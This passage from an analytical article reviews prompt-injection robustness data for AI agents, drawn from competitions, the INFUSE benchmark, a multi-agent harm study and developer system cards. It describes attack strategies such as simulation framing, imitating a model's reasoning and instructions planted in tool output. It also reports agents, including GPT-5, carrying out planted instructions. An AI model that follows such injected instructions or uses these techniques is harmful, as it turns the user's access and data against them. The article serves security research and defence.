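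The researchers suggest that an attack able to beat strong safety training must exploit something more fundamental in how models follow instructions. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if some attacks were just stronger than others and some models more resistant. An attack strong enough to break the most resistant model would then usually break the others, even if each model failed for a different reason.

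Practising on a cheap open model does little to prepare an attacker for Opus 4.5, but an attack that breaks Opus 4.5 also works on much of the market. One attack template presents the agent's surroundings as a simulation that the attacker controls. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. One participant submitted all 63 successful versions.

The most successful of 27 strategies was to imitate the model's own reasoning, as the work on role confusion would predict. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% across all attempts. The advantage is small, and most of the models had their reasoning turned off, so the competition provides little evidence of how well this works on a model that is reasoning. Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injections by ignoring instructions in data, was less robust than the Claude and GPT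 models.

### Longer runs and more compromises

Benchmarks give every model the same kind of test, unlike competitions, where participants choose which models to attack and learn as they go. *INFUSE*, from October 2026, sets agents 40 long computing tasks and plants one of 56 attacks in the material they work with, including file names, settings and the output of other programs. It tested 19 models without defences in 26,220 runs. A language model judged that the attack had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in 19.6% of runs on average. Software that looked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or an altered password, found it in 15.4%.

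The judge's rate had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores across 16 of the models. This is close to the competition's result and just as uncertain, with a confidence interval from about −0.68 to 0.25. The 16 models didn't include GPT-5 or GPT-5.4, two of the most capable.

Run length had a closer relationship with attack success. Models that took more steps on the same tasks when nobody was attacking them were compromised more often under attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. Among runs of the same model, however, the correlation was about zero, which suggests that attacks don't succeed more often simply because a longer run gives the agent more to read and more chances to go wrong. Some models may be both more thorough and more willing to act on whatever they find. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of its job and carried them out alongside the user's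 request, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

The software around a model matters as well. The researchers replayed 456 successful attacks with the same models inside two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% worked again. The products' structured tools may have helped block the rest. However, the researchers chose these attacks because they had worked once, and such attacks often fail on a second try even if nothing changes. In the second competition, many attacks failed when the organisers re-ran them on the same model they had originally broken.

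### Security by incompetence

In the AgentDojo results from 2024, weak agents seemed to resist attacks partly because they failed to complete the attacker's task. Researchers sometimes call this security by incompetence, and it can hide an improvement in a model's judgement. If a weak agent accepts half of all planted instructions but completes only 20% of those, attacks succeed 10% of the time. If its successor accepts only 30% but completes 90% of those, attacks succeed 27% of the time, even though the successor is harder to fool.

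*INFUSE* can be used to look for this effect, because its judge counts runs in which the attack influenced the agent and its software separately checks for actual damage.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Runs judged compromised | Runs with verified damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
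| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |

For the two weakest models, the software verified damage about half as often as the judge reported a compromise. For GPT-5, the two rates were almost equal. Across the 18 models with complete figures, the share of ordinary tasks completed barely correlates with the judge's compromise rate (0.07) but correlates more strongly with the rate of verified damage (0.46). More competent agents seem no more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but they do seem more likely to succeed in carrying them out.

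This comparison is rough because the judge also misses some cases. It flagged 12.6% of GPT-5.4's runs, while the software found damage in 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged rate, 3.2%, because a spending limit cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against treating that as robustness.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, August 2025) found that more capable models, meaning those that produced better work, were generally easier to lead into harm. The researchers built five teams of agents for jobs such as planning trips and writing software. They told one hostile agent in a team to persuade the other agents to take one of 238 harmful actions while appearing to do its normal work. The attack succeeded 67.6% of the time with Llama 8B and 81.7% with Llama 70B. It succeeded 62.4% of the time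 with GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% with GPT-4.1.

The hostile agent ran on the same model as its victims, though, so a better model also made a better attacker. The researchers' other tests avoided this problem by using fixed text. An instruction planted in a tool's output worked about equally often on the two Llama models, at 27.5% for the smaller and 30.9% for the larger. The gap was wider when the instruction was added to the user's request, at 52.0% and 64.1%. The attacker's skill may therefore explain some of the trend but probably not all of it. The larger Llama could also have been more obedient or better at completing the task.

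Qwen3, a reasoning model, went against the trend. Its overall rate of 40.1% was the lowest of the eight models, compared with 70.8% for the older Qwen2.5. Qwen3 did especially well in a debate where the hostile agent had to persuade the others of something false, but it was the most vulnerable model in travel planning, at 94.6%.

Security by incompetence also provides less protection as agents improve. If an agent already completes 90% of what it accepts, further improvement can raise an attacker's success rate by at most a ninth. After that, the rate depends almost entirely on whether the agent accepts the instruction. This may partly explain why stronger agents looked more vulnerable in 2024 but no longer did in the competitions, where some of the harmful actions were as simple as marking an email as read. It would not apply to attacks that require long, difficult tasks, because agents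 can still get much better at those.

### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that come with new models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, strong injections had a 63% success rate against Opus 4.5 within a hundred attempts. The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% on the same benchmark for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

Attack rates for the next model, Opus 4.6, varied so much by environment that a single figure for the model can be misleading. VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reported that attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%.

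In 2025, the attacks in the benchmark from the first competition broke most agents in nearly every job within 10 to 100 attempts. By mid-2026, Claude models had done so well on that benchmark for several releases that Anthropic retired it. Its replacement drew on newer attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, and Anthropic added tests in which the attacks came from professionals or from software that learns from its failures. The table gives the results from the Opus 5 system card. All the models reasoned before acting, and none had extra safeguards.

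| Model | Competition attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Graphical interface, per attempt | Web browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every test, which is good evidence of progress between two versions of one product. Capability doesn't predict the rest of the ranking. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, yet Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the four in coding and in the browser. Mythos 5's attack rate in the browser was about 30 times Sonnet 5's, although Mythos 5 was one of the safer models in the other tests.

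Reasoning had no consistent effect either. With reasoning turned on, the attack rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Other companies' models did worse on the competition attacks. The best was Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions was the most robust, at 20.0%, and the other two were at 30.4% and 43.9%. This ordering resembles that of the Claude 4.5 models.

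The most widely reported result came from the browser test, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the model ran with a set of safeguards called auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a sign that the problem might be over. Auto mode adds one program that looks for injections in whatever the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions, so the result describes the whole system rather than the model alone. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true share of situations that an attacker could break with ten tries could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Testers had also first developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7.

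### The same model against a better attacker

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, included new results for Opus 5. Anthropic had enlarged the set of competition attacks from 1,130 to 1,804, and the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The rise mainly reflects the change in the test, not a decline in Opus 5's security. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%.

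The coding results changed far more. Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, for longer and with more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5, compared with 0.56% in the earlier system card, and succeeded at least once in every scenario.

Some of that increase comes from a change in Anthropic's test. By then, a filter was passing any request that looked like a cyberattack to the older Opus 4.8 to answer instead. With the previous attacker, Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. If the share was the same this time, Opus 5 must still have followed at least 79% of the attacks it handled itself. Anthropic calls the test with the new attacker highly permissive because the attacker could practise on the exact scenarios it would face. Real attackers rarely can, but the result shows that a low success rate for one attacker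 does little to guarantee a low rate for the next.

The less capable Sonnet 5 held up much better, at 19.47%. Without reasoning, its rate was 40.30%, so in this test reasoning clearly helped.

The filter meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking evidently made prompt injection easier, because it handed most of the coding requests to a model that was easier to hijack. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and the attack rate was 9.26%. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have contained milder attacks, since the filter had let them through, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the others.

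These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic has already released Opus 5.5 to succeed Opus 5, and it replaced Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### More exposure at a lower rate

A falling attack rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. The expected number is roughly

N × h × p

where N is the number of times people run an agent, h is the share of runs in which it reads an attack, and p is the chance that the attack works. Imagine a company whose agents do 10,000 jobs a month and meet an attack in one job out of 1,000. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, the company can expect one successful attack every two months. A year later, it has agents that are ten times as hard to hijack, so p is 0.5%. But they now do 500,000 jobs a month and read more web pages and email from strangers, so they meet an attack in one job out of 500.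 The company can expect five successful attacks a month, ten times as many as before.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good public figures for h. It is probably very low for most users today, and it could stay low if better defences discourage attackers. It could also rise quickly because attacks take little effort to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

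Losses are also less even than the formula suggests, because agents that use the same model with the same settings tend to respond to the same email in the same way. If a thousand people use such agents, an attack with a 0.1% chance of success would hijack one agent on average, but in practice it might hijack none on most days and occasionally hundreds in a day.

New tools can raise the risk even if the model stays the same. Within 15 attempts, no competition attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it used ordinary software tools, and only 0.3% succeeded when it was coding, but 4.1% succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Giving a safe coding agent control of a screen and mouse may therefore make it easier to hijack. Tools also determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. An agent is fairly harmless if it can read private files but can't send anything, or if it can send messages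 but has no access to private data. Anthropic considers the combination of private data and the power to act especially dangerous, but office assistants are useful because they have both. Designs such as CaMeL are meant to limit the damage however likely an attack is to succeed.

More capable agents can also be more exposed to attack, because people give them more work and wider access. The correlations from the competitions and *INFUSE* don't capture this effect, because the stronger models in those tests have no more access than the weaker ones. A capable model could be harder to hijack than a weak one in every test and still account for more of the successful attacks, because far more people give it access to their email.
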